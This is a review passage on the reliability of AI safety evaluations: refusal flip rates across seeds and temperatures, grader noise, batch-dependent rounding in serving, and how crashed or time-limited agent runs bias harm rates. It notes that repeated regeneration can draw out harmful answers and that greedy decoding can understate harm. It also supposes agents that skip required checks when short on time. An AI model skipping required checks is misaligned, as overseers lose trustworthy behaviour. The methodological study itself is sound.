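Larsen tested how often refusals change with the seed and the temperature. The study used 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, without any jailbreak text. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request at four temperatures with five seeds each, which gave 70,080 responses. Top-p and top-k were off. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded every response as REFUSE, PARTIAL or COMPLY. The table shows the share of requests whose five labels at a given temperature were not all the same.

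| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average flip rate rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Much of the rise happens by 0.3, so a "low" temperature is not a close substitute for greedy decoding. When Larsen counted a flip anywhere among the 20 responses to a prompt, the rate was 18% to 28%, depending on the model.

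Flip rates depend on the number of runs, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. A prompt with a 5% chance of a harmful response will flip about 10% of the time in two runs, 23% of the time in five and 64% of the time in twenty. A flip rate also counts a prompt with one differing label the same as a prompt whose labels split evenly. Larsen therefore added a stricter measure, which calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable by this measure.

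Many of the flips involve hedged answers, labeled PARTIAL. The average flip rate over 20 responses falls from 24.9% to 17.8% when PARTIAL is counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it is counted as refusal. An evaluator who reports only "harmful" or "not harmful" will therefore see about half to three quarters of the flips that the three labels show.

The instability is also concentrated in copyright requests. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests, 20% of misinformation requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. These percentages imply about 132 unstable prompts in total, but the paper's highest count for any one model is 125, so either the categories overlap or the figures come from different data. That discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between copyright and the other subjects,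 so the flip rate depends heavily on the prompt set. An evaluation of weapons requests would probably give much steadier results than one of requests for song lyrics.

Responses can become less consistent without becoming less safe. The share of responses labeled COMPLY was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, although flips were most common there. Larsen suspects that some of the high-temperature responses were too incoherent to count as compliance. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found the opposite trend with 100 responses per prompt from a small Gemma model. Its failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Broadwater also counted non-refusals that were not explicitly harmful as failures, which may account for part of the difference. Because these two studies of small models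 disagree on the direction of the effect, they don't support a general rule for correcting a score from one temperature to another.

Larsen also measured how well a single response represents a prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B as the grader this time, one response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of the five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. With three responses, the match rate was 99.7% at temperature 0 and 94.8% at temperature 1.

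These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the single response is one of the five that determine the majority. If a prompt's label is a coin flip, the single response will match the majority 69% of the time, whereas a response from outside the five would match it 50% of the time. The majority label is also the wrong target for a harm rate. If a prompt draws a harmful response 30% of the time, a majority vote over five responses is harmful only 16% of the time, so voting nearly halves that prompt's contribution to the score. Wang notes that averaging over responses or fixing the seed keeps the expected score the same, while lowering the temperature or voting changes it. Larsen's recommendation of three to ten responses is sound as long as the evaluator averages the labels.

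### How much of this was the grader

The flips at temperature 0 could come from the model's output or from the grader, so Larsen compared the response texts. Llama 3.1 8B gave five byte-identical greedy responses for 643 prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 154, because greedy output can still vary with how the serving stack batches requests. The grader ran at its default temperature of 1 and gave mixed labels to identical responses for 1 of the 643 Llama prompts and 9 of the 154 Qwen prompts.

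At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore grader noise. This is a lower bound because the check covers only the prompts where all five texts matched. The grader may have been just as inconsistent on the other 722 prompts, but the texts there also differed, so the check cannot show which flips the grader caused. If its rate of mixed labels there was the same 5.8%, the grader alone would have been enough to flip about 51 prompts in total, more than half of the 81. The true rate could be lower or higher. Larsen could not run the check on Qwen 3 or Gemma 3, and assuming a figure for those models would be risky because the results for Llama and Qwen 2.5 were very different.

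The choice of grader also affected the results. Over all 20 responses, 32% of Llama's prompts flipped when Llama 3.1 70B graded them and 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku did. On the 35,005 responses that both graders labeled, Llama 3.1 70B marked 5.6% as COMPLY and Haiku 8.3%. When Larsen kept only the responses on which they agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that discarding disputed responses also removes borderline answers that the model really gave, so the drop is not a measure of grader noise.

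No human labeled the responses, so the study measures how consistent the labels are but can't show which were right. It also includes no models above 12 billion parameters and no adversarial prompts.

### What temperature 0 can hide

In a section titled "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller argues against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Miller reuses the test on which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this time with true/false questions that the model answers in a single token. At temperature 1, the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the variance within questions but raises the variance between them to 1/4.

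With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so the evaluator gains nothing by using temperature 0. With many answers per question, temperature 1 is much better, because averaging can reduce the variance toward 1/12, while at temperature 0 it stays at 1/4. On 200 questions, those variances give standard errors of 2.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The greedy score will look more reliable on a rerun, because the same questions give the same answers, but it is a worse estimate of performance on other questions than the averaged score at temperature 1.

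In this example the average score stays at one half. Miller gives another in which the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Greedy decoding then raises the average from 2/3 to 3/4 and multiplies the variance between questions by about five.

The shift can be much larger for harm rates. Suppose the opening token decides whether a response is harmful. A model with a 10% chance of giving a harmful response to any prompt then has a harm rate of 0% under greedy decoding, with no variance. A second model gives harmful responses to one prompt in six, 60% of the time, and never to the rest. Its harm rate is also 10% at temperature 1, but 17% under greedy decoding. In a test with greedy decoding, the first model would look perfectly safe and the second far worse, although users at temperature 1 would see harmful responses from both at the same rate.

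Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the model's most common behavior. If three different refusal openings have a 20% chance each and one compliant opening has 30%, the model refuses at least 60% of the time at temperature 1 but complies every time at temperature 0. How often this mismatch occurs depends on how varied a model's refusals are. It is probably rare for Qwen 2.5 7B, since Howard and colleagues found that 87 of its 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I".

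Temperature 0 can still be used to evaluate a product that runs at temperature 0, and Miller makes an exception for that case. Larsen recommends such settings for safety-critical deployments because they are more stable. Greedy decoding can also reveal, with little compute, that something has changed between two versions of a model. But it is a mistake to measure at temperature 0 because the score is steadier and then report that score as the harm rate of a product that samples at temperature 1.

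### Average rates and worst-of-many rates

A harm rate is an average over responses, so a developer can use it to estimate how many harmful responses to expect from a given amount of traffic. But someone who wants a harmful answer and can press "regenerate" cares about the chance of getting at least one in k tries. For a single prompt with harm probability p on each independent try, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, it is 9.6% for ten tries and 63% for a hundred.

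The average harm rate across a prompt set is not enough to calculate the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response. The table gives that share for three models that all have an average harm rate of 10%.

| How the harmful responses are spread | In 10 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt in ten, every time | 10% | 10% |
| One prompt in six, 60% of the time | 17% | 17% |
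| Every prompt, 10% of the time | 65% | Over 99.9% |

Real models fall between these extremes. Howard and colleagues report that at temperature 1, Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat about 5% of its greedy refusals in a single run, and 14% of the prompts behind those refusals got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten runs. If every prompt had carried the same 5% risk, the ten-run figure would have been about 40%. The 5% includes some garbled responses, which the 14% excludes, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Most of the lost refusals come from a minority of prompts that fail repeatedly.

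Across the seven models, between 3% and 17% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding got at least one non-refusal in ten tries at temperature 1, and between 14.5% and 38% did at temperature 2. Some of the prompts were benign and the models should have answered them, so these percentages are not harm rates. They count only changes from refusal to non-refusal, so they leave out prompts that a model answers under greedy decoding but refuses at temperature 1.

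Larsen's estimate for a persistent user is more alarming, but it covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model (13%) in which the model complied at least once in 20 responses. Among these, the median expected number of tries before compliance was two. This selection leaves out most of the rare failures. A prompt with a 1% chance of compliance per response has only an 18% chance of being included, and if it is, its estimated rate will be at least 5%. The median therefore describes prompts that a model complies with fairly often, and gives little information about the other 87%.

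Confusing the two measures can also distort conclusions about sample size. The expected average failure rate of independent responses is the same for one response as for a hundred, although more responses make the average more precise. The share of prompts with at least one failure increases with the number of responses. Broadwater reports that failure probabilities increased with the number of responses per prompt before levelling off, and concludes that tests with up to three responses systematically underestimate risk. Such small tests do miss many prompts that fail occasionally, but they give an unbiased estimate of how often the model fails overall.

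Five responses can't distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails 2% of the time, so an evaluator who wants a worst-of-100 figure has to collect close to 100 responses per prompt or assume how the risk is distributed. Adding new prompts improves an estimate of the average more than repeating old ones does, but estimating the worst case requires repeated responses.

### Larger models, reasoning models and missing settings

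Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, and the few results for larger models are mixed. When Gemma 4 models were given ten tries at temperature 1 on prompts they had refused under greedy decoding, the smallest model gave a non-refusal on 10.5% of the prompts, the middle one on 16.9% and the largest on 6.8%. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model that Howard and colleagues tested, kept fewer of its refusals than Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama ran with a different method of cutting off unlikely tokens. Broadwater included GPT-4o and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, with up to 100 responses per prompt, and found that models with similar scores on a shallow test could differ twofold in their failure rates. The paper reports no flip rates to compare with Larsen's.

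The lack of data on reasoning models is a bigger gap. These models generate a long chain of intermediate text before the answer, so the first visible token no longer determines much. Sampling the extra tokens could add variation, or the reasoning could lead to the same decision almost every time. Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in every model that had it, so their results don't show which happens.

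For many commercial models, evaluators can no longer choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still describe requests with custom sampling settings for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 return an error if a request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted a similar error, which showed that the model accepted only the default temperature of 1. A table in another thread on the forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". An evaluator who wants greedy decoding from that model would therefore have to switch off its reasoning, which would change more about its behavior than how it samples.

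An advantage of fixed settings is that the evaluator samples the model as its users do and can't lower the temperature to get a steadier score. But repeated responses are then the only way to reduce within-prompt variance. Comparisons also get harder, because an older model's score at temperature 0 has no counterpart for its successor. Rankings may hold up better than scores when the settings change. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven models at two temperatures on a test of cultural values and found that their order held up. That test has no right answers and involves no refusals, so it only weakly supports the same claim about safety rankings.

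A setting that is ignored without an error is more dangerous. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states on its *sonnet 5* page that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature, and that requests containing one will succeed but the value will have no effect. An evaluation script that set the temperature to 0 for an older model would keep running, and its report would list a temperature of 0 for responses sampled at the provider's default. Evaluators can check for this by sending one borderline prompt twenty times, since nearly all the responses should begin with the same words under greedy decoding.

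## Serving nondeterminism: why the same request can get a different answer

The same request often returns different text even at temperature 0, where the sampler makes no random choices. This happens even when evaluators run an open model on their own machines. The differences start with rounding in the serving stack. They frequently change the wording of long responses, but available measurements suggest they seldom turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

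### From rounding to a different word

Computers store a language model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of each addition is rounded to fit. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, shows that a list of eight numbers can produce 102 different sums, depending on the order.

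Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs) in short number formats, which round more coarsely than longer ones. BF16, a common short format, keeps the equivalent of two or three decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

GPU kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic, divide long sums among many small processors. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example with four numbers, a, b, c and d, from one request. If the request is alone, the kernel computes a + b on one processor and c + d on another to keep both busy, then adds the two results. If the batch contains four requests, there is enough work to give each request's whole sum to a single processor, so one processor adds a, b, c and d in turn. Both methods are valid, but their results can differ because of rounding.

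Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that the order in which they add numbers can change with batch size. An evaluator who sends the same prompt at noon and at midnight may therefore get different rounding.

A server would repeat its output if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, but each user controls only their own requests. Many engineers had blamed a different mechanism, in which the GPU adds results from parallel processors in the unpredictable order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main cause. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time.

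The rounding differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one run that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word.

Such shifts are much smaller when the model is nearly certain. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts in different batches on four models and found significant variation in token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but much less near 0 or 1. This follows from the softmax formula, in which a small change δ in one token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, or 0.25δ at 50% and only 0.01δ at 99%. If a model refuses a prompt with near certainty, a change of batch is therefore unlikely to turn the refusal into compliance.

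Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the responses quickly diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two responses to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for most requests almost no tokens matched right after it.

In the main experiment in the Thinking Machines Lab post, the lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times with greedy decoding and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched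 to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Both birthplaces are correct, so a grader checking facts would have given both texts the same label. Most divergences probably have little effect on refusals too, because a model usually refuses in its first few words and these texts split only at the 103rd token. Reasoning models may be affected more, because they can generate thousands of tokens before they refuse or comply.

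### The nine-point figure

Yuan and colleagues measured how these divergences affect accuracy. They ran four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and coding tests, using greedy decoding and 12 hardware settings that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Their abstract reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy", a figure that comes from running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 on the AIME'24 mathematics competition.

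The exact figure, 9.15 percentage points, is the standard deviation across the 12 settings, so the best and worst settings must have been at least 17 points apart. But AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The two models without reasoning training had standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.9 points on AIME'24 and less than 1 point on MATH500.

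Much of the nine-point figure also comes from a few runs on four L40S GPUs, where the standard deviation across the three batch sizes was 13.5 points. In the other three combinations of GPU type and number, it was between 3.3 and 5.8. A safety evaluation with several hundred prompts is closer in size to MATH500, so about one point is a better starting guess for its standard deviation, although none of these tests involved refusals.

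With FP32, the nine-point variation on AIME'24 disappeared, and the 1.04 points on MATH500 fell to 0.12. This is strong evidence that rounding was the cause. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run, but it takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Their less demanding alternative, LayerCast, stores the model in BF16 and converts each layer to FP32 just before using it.

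The paper's data don't establish its warning that, for evaluations with random sampling, BF16 may require substantially more runs than FP32 to reach the same statistical confidence. With 16 sampled answers per AIME'24 question, the DeepSeek model's average score had a standard deviation across settings of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. If the variance within questions was 0.1, ordinary sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With 64 answers, the standard deviation was lower in BF16 (0.4 points) than in FP32 (0.7).

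There is also a statistical reason to doubt the warning. The total variance of yes-or-no labels depends only on the average harm probability, so if each response has a fresh seed and its own small rounding error, the errors add no variance as long as they leave that average unchanged. They do prevent an exact replay with the old seeds. A rounding difference that affects every response in the same direction, as a hardware change might cause, would not average out.

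Some apparent differences between machines come from changes in the prompt. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the standard chat format for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the prompts changed, and the resulting differences in output looked like differences between GPUs. In one comparison, this raised the share of prompts with diverging outputs by 37.6 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore save the full text sent to the model, including anything the software adds.

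### How often batching changes a refusal

The most direct evidence on safety labels comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), which combines four studies. Kadadekar kept the prompts, weights and greedy decoding fixed, changed how the server batched the requests, and counted how often the safety labels flipped. Kadadekar also tested questions about knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness to check whether batching affects all kinds of output equally.

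In Kadadekar's study of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, 0.51% of the safety labels flipped, compared with 0.14% of the capability labels. But when a reviewer read 63 of the candidate flips, only 17 were real changes in behavior. The other 46 were errors by the automated grader, which had, for example, given a different label to a reworded refusal. The corrected flip rate is about 0.16%.

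That is close to the uncorrected rate for capability questions, so the grader may have caused most of the apparent weakness of refusals. Refusals are harder for a simple program to label than multiple-choice answers because their wording varies so much. The correction depends on a single reviewer, and nobody measured whether a second would have agreed.

The pattern also did not hold in a larger study of 15 models. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels, and the safety flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The method of safety training did not detectably predict the rate, although 15 models are too few to rule out a connection. The study used automated labels without the human correction. If the same share of its flips were real, the highest rate would be about 0.6%.

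The best predictor of safety flips was how often batching changed a model's text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is inevitable, because a deterministic grader can't change its label unless the text changes. The result is still useful, since comparing texts takes little compute and no grader. An evaluator could run the prompts at two batch sizes and investigate further only if many responses differ.

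Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch, and found no overall effect. However, the test could detect only changes of 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm from the logs that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips that had a clear direction, 28 went toward the unsafe answer. In the 15-model study, by contrast, more flips went toward refusal (159) than toward compliance (81). The evidence therefore doesn't show that batching generally makes models either safer or less safe.

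The fourth study tested the cause directly. Kadadekar took 55 cases whose labels had changed in the three-model study and reran them on one type of GPU. Twenty-two labels flipped with standard kernels, while no labels or texts changed with batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence that the order of additions caused those flips. Kadadekar selected cases that had flipped before, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often flips happen.

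These rates are far below the 5% to 12% that Larsen found at temperature 0, but Larsen compared five runs using three labels, and the grader caused some of those flips. Kadadekar's kernel test covers only three small models on one serving stack. None of the four studies covers very large models or random sampling, so an evaluator who needs a flip rate for a frontier model has to measure it.

### How far flips can move a score

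The harm rate can't change between two runs by more than the flip rate. Suppose that, out of n prompts, a labels change from safe to harmful and b change from harmful to safe. The flip rate is (a + b)/n and the harm rate changes by (a − b)/n, which is no larger than the flip rate in absolute value.

At Kadadekar's corrected flip rate of 0.16%, batching could therefore change a harm rate by at most 0.16 percentage points. For a 5% harm rate on 400 prompts, the ordinary standard error is 1.1 points, about seven times larger. At the highest flip rate in the 15-model study, 2.39%, the score could change by up to 2.4 points, but only if every flip went the same way. That rate would produce about ten flips in 400 prompts. If each flip is independent and equally likely to go either way, the net change is typically about three labels, or 0.8 points.

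In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, a flip rate of at most 2.5%. Accuracy ranged from 93.71% to 94.01%, a difference of four problems, so counting changed texts would have greatly exaggerated the effect on the score.

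The limit is less reassuring for small categories. If a report gives a harm rate for a category with ten prompts, one flip changes that rate by 10 percentage points. The limit also applies only to the runs that produced the flip rate, so flips between batch sizes on one machine can't show how far a score would change on another provider's servers.

### The price of identical outputs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and an order that works well for a large batch may leave much of the GPU idle for a small one. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each with a small Qwen model. Standard kernels took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with an improved attention routine took 42.

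Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes that follow the same approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version. Gond and colleagues found that this version processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large offline workloads. A single request that needed determinism could also slow the others in its batch, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. With 11 requests running, this reduced the rate from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

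The LLM-42 system does the extra computation needed for deterministic output only when someone requests it. It generates tokens with the fast kernels, then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks, for which the kernels always add numbers in the same order. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next one from the recomputed version, discards the rest and continues from there. Checking a block is much faster than generating it because the GPU can process all its tokens at once. With one deterministic request among 11, the system produced 911 tokens per second. Even when every request needed determinism, it had to regenerate at most 11% of the tokens in any workload tested.

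CoRun, built by Zhao and colleagues, uses the standard kernels but keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt alone, then pads every generation batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, such as 256. It processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The method suits a large evaluation that keeps most of each batch filled with real requests. CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when a batch of more than 64 entries held only one active request.

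The smallest slowdown comes from Xin and colleagues' system, Detent. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the server switches between them, or changes their settings, as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that control these choices and fixes them in advance. On two models running on four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. But operators have to tune it for their traffic. In one test on long documents, settings chosen for short chats took more than four times as long as settings chosen for those documents.

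Even the older modes are fast enough for most safety evaluators. A run with a few thousand prompts may take minutes longer, but every response can be reproduced. The slowdown matters more to companies that serve millions of users, and those companies decide which kernels an outside evaluator's requests will use. Detent makes it harder to argue that determinism is too expensive to offer.

Reproducing randomly sampled responses also requires controlling the random draws. CoRun attaches the random numbers to each request, so they stay the same if the request changes position in the batch. Setting a seed alone may not guarantee this. Xin and colleagues found that in SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded requests got different outputs when another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

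All these guarantees have limits. CoRun's holds only when the hardware, software version, number format and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, partly addresses this by using a fixed order of additions on every type of GPU. Its main matrix calculations gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia hardware, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Other parts of the model still use the serving program's own routines, so responses may still differ even when the matrix calculations are identical.

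### Repeatable is not the same as correct

A deterministic server returns the same text every time, but this does not make that text more likely to be right than the other possible texts. In the Feynman experiment, the batch-invariant kernels removed the variation without making the answer more accurate. If a model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply with a harmful request, a deterministic evaluation will record the same label on every run, but another type of GPU could produce the opposite label just as consistently.

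Xin and colleagues tuned Detent separately for low and high load, and the two versions added numbers in different orders. On GSM8K, Qwen3-30B scored 93.48% with one version and 94.16% with the other, a gap of nine problems. That gap is larger than the four-problem range of scores on the ordinary server, even though each version of Detent gives repeatable answers. An evaluator who used only one version would see no variation and might conclude that the score was exact.

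Even with deterministic kernels, a new version of a model has slightly different weights, which can reverse near-ties between tokens just as rounding does. A few changed labels between versions may therefore reflect close calls rather than a real change in safety, so the evaluator still needs a standard error. Token probabilities can help identify the close calls. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive a response is to rounding, though an evaluator would still need to check that the uncertain tokens affect the label.

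Determinism is most useful for finding out why a label changed, because only the grader can give identical responses different labels. If an evaluator changes only the batch size and the text changes, the serving stack must be responsible. But a test with special kernels doesn't fully represent a product that runs on standard ones, so Kadadekar recommends repeating refusal tests with the batch settings and kernels that users will get. Kadadekar also recommends first checking the effects of compressing the model's weights, because related studies on the same serving stack found that compression caused much larger changes than batching.

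## Test environments, failed runs and model providers

Many safety tests now examine agents, which are models that use tools to run programs, edit files and send messages over many steps. An agent usually works inside a container, an isolated software environment with its own share of memory and processor time. A program called a harness passes commands and results between the model and the container. If the container runs out of memory or time, the run ends early and the evaluator has to decide how to score it.

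### Memory and time limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands in a terminal, with recommended memory and processor power for each task. When Anthropic ran it, the scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, traces the mismatch to how each system enforced the limits. A container system has one setting for the memory it reserves for a task and another for the memory use at which it kills the task. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a momentary spike ended the run, while the leaderboard's system tolerated short overruns.

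Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks at six resource settings, from this strict one to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the strict setting to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate didn't change significantly up to the threefold setting, but it was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than at the strict setting.

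Up to the threefold setting, the extra memory mostly prevented errors in runs that then failed anyway, so the test became more stable but not easier. Above that setting, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every run saved from an error had succeeded, about 2 points of the increase would be unexplained. These probably came from approaches that only work with plenty of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a full set of data-science packages, which uses up a small container's memory before they write any code. Other models implement the mathematics themselves and pass at either setting. The uncapped test therefore measures a somewhat different ability from the strict one.

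The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software projects and need less memory. Giving them five times the memory raised the success rate by 1.54 percentage points across 227 problems, each run ten times.

Time limits can matter more than memory. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that over half of the failed runs on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench had hit the time limit. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with the benchmark's baseline harness. Most of that gap disappeared when they extended the time limit up to 32-fold, so Codex had helped mainly by making the model faster.

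These tests all measured capability, not harmful behavior, but the same limits apply in safety tests. For example, if a test asks an agent to crack a file of stolen passwords, a small container may kill the cracking program. The evaluator would then record no harm from an agent that would have succeeded on a larger machine. Tight limits probably lower harm rates on tasks like this one, but they could raise them in tests of whether agents follow rules, because an agent with little time left may be more likely to skip a required check.

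### How far agent scores move on a rerun

Agent scores also vary when the limits stay fixed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 agent runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The study combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and repeated the benchmark ten times for each of the 12 combinations. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8. The gap overstates how much a single rerun would change the score, because it compares extremes. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the benchmark differ by about 1.7 points on average.

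Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier, and it lowered the success rate of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the harnesses. Two temperature-0 runs by another model produced identical text for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in the wording of the model's reasoning. One run then searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug.

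The study doesn't separate variation in the environment from variation in the serving stack, but it gives weak evidence against large disturbances that affect a whole run at once, such as a slow server. If tasks vary independently, a score near 31% on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of at most 2.1 points. All 12 measured standard deviations are below the corresponding limits for their scores.

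Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Those numbers apply to runs on the same 500 tasks and leave out the variation from choosing different tasks.

Results can vary much more when several agents act together. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) had four agents each run one company in a simulated supply chain. In two sets of games with the same seeds and no technical failures, the measured swings in one company's orders differed by a factor of up to 17, because each company passed on and enlarged small differences in earlier orders.

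### Crashed runs are missing data

Capability tests often count a crash as a failure. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, does this and calls the rule conservative, because it can only lower an agent's score. In a safety test, the equivalent rule counts a crashed run as "no harmful action", which lowers the harm rate and makes the agent look safer.

Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs, 10 crash, and 9 of the other 90 are harmful. The harm rate is 9% if the evaluator counts the crashed runs as harmless and 10% if the evaluator drops them. Had all 100 runs finished, the rate could have been anywhere from 9%, if none of the crashed runs had been harmful, to 19%, if all of them had.

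The 10% figure is right only if the crashed runs would have been harmful as often as the others. That's doubtful, because a refusal takes one message while a harmful task may take hundreds of steps and a lot of memory. Suppose the agent refused in 70 of the 100 runs and attempted the task in the other 30, and all 10 crashes happened during attempts. Of the 20 attempts that finished, 9 were harmful. If the crashed attempts would have been harmful at the same rate, the true harm rate is 13.5%.

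The distance between the bounds equals the crash rate, so more runs don't narrow it. The bounds would be 5.8 points apart at Anthropic's strict setting and half a point apart with no cap. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

Another option is to rerun whatever crashed. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) adopted this rule after counting 30 episodes that ended in connection errors as failures. It works well when the cause is unrelated to the agent, such as a network outage. If the agent's own actions caused the crash, repeating the run until it finishes favors runs in which the agent did something less demanding. Unlike dropping crashed runs, rerunning them has the advantage that prompts that frequently crash keep their full weight in the average.

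A crashed run may also contain enough evidence to grade. If the agent deleted a customer's records before the container failed, the run was harmful however it would have ended. But if a run reaches its time limit after 20 harmless steps, the agent might still have caused harm later. Statisticians call such an observation censored. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a review of tests and incidents, found that 79 evaluations did not distinguish running out of budget from failure, and 58 did not record safe stopping as an outcome.

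Crashes can raise a harm count too. Amar's software at first logged every failed request to a model as a rule violation. This added 22 false violations to the 288 decisions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 8 to those of GPT-6 Luna. In the corrected results, each model had one real violation. Amar recommends reporting separately the cases where the agent never made a decision.

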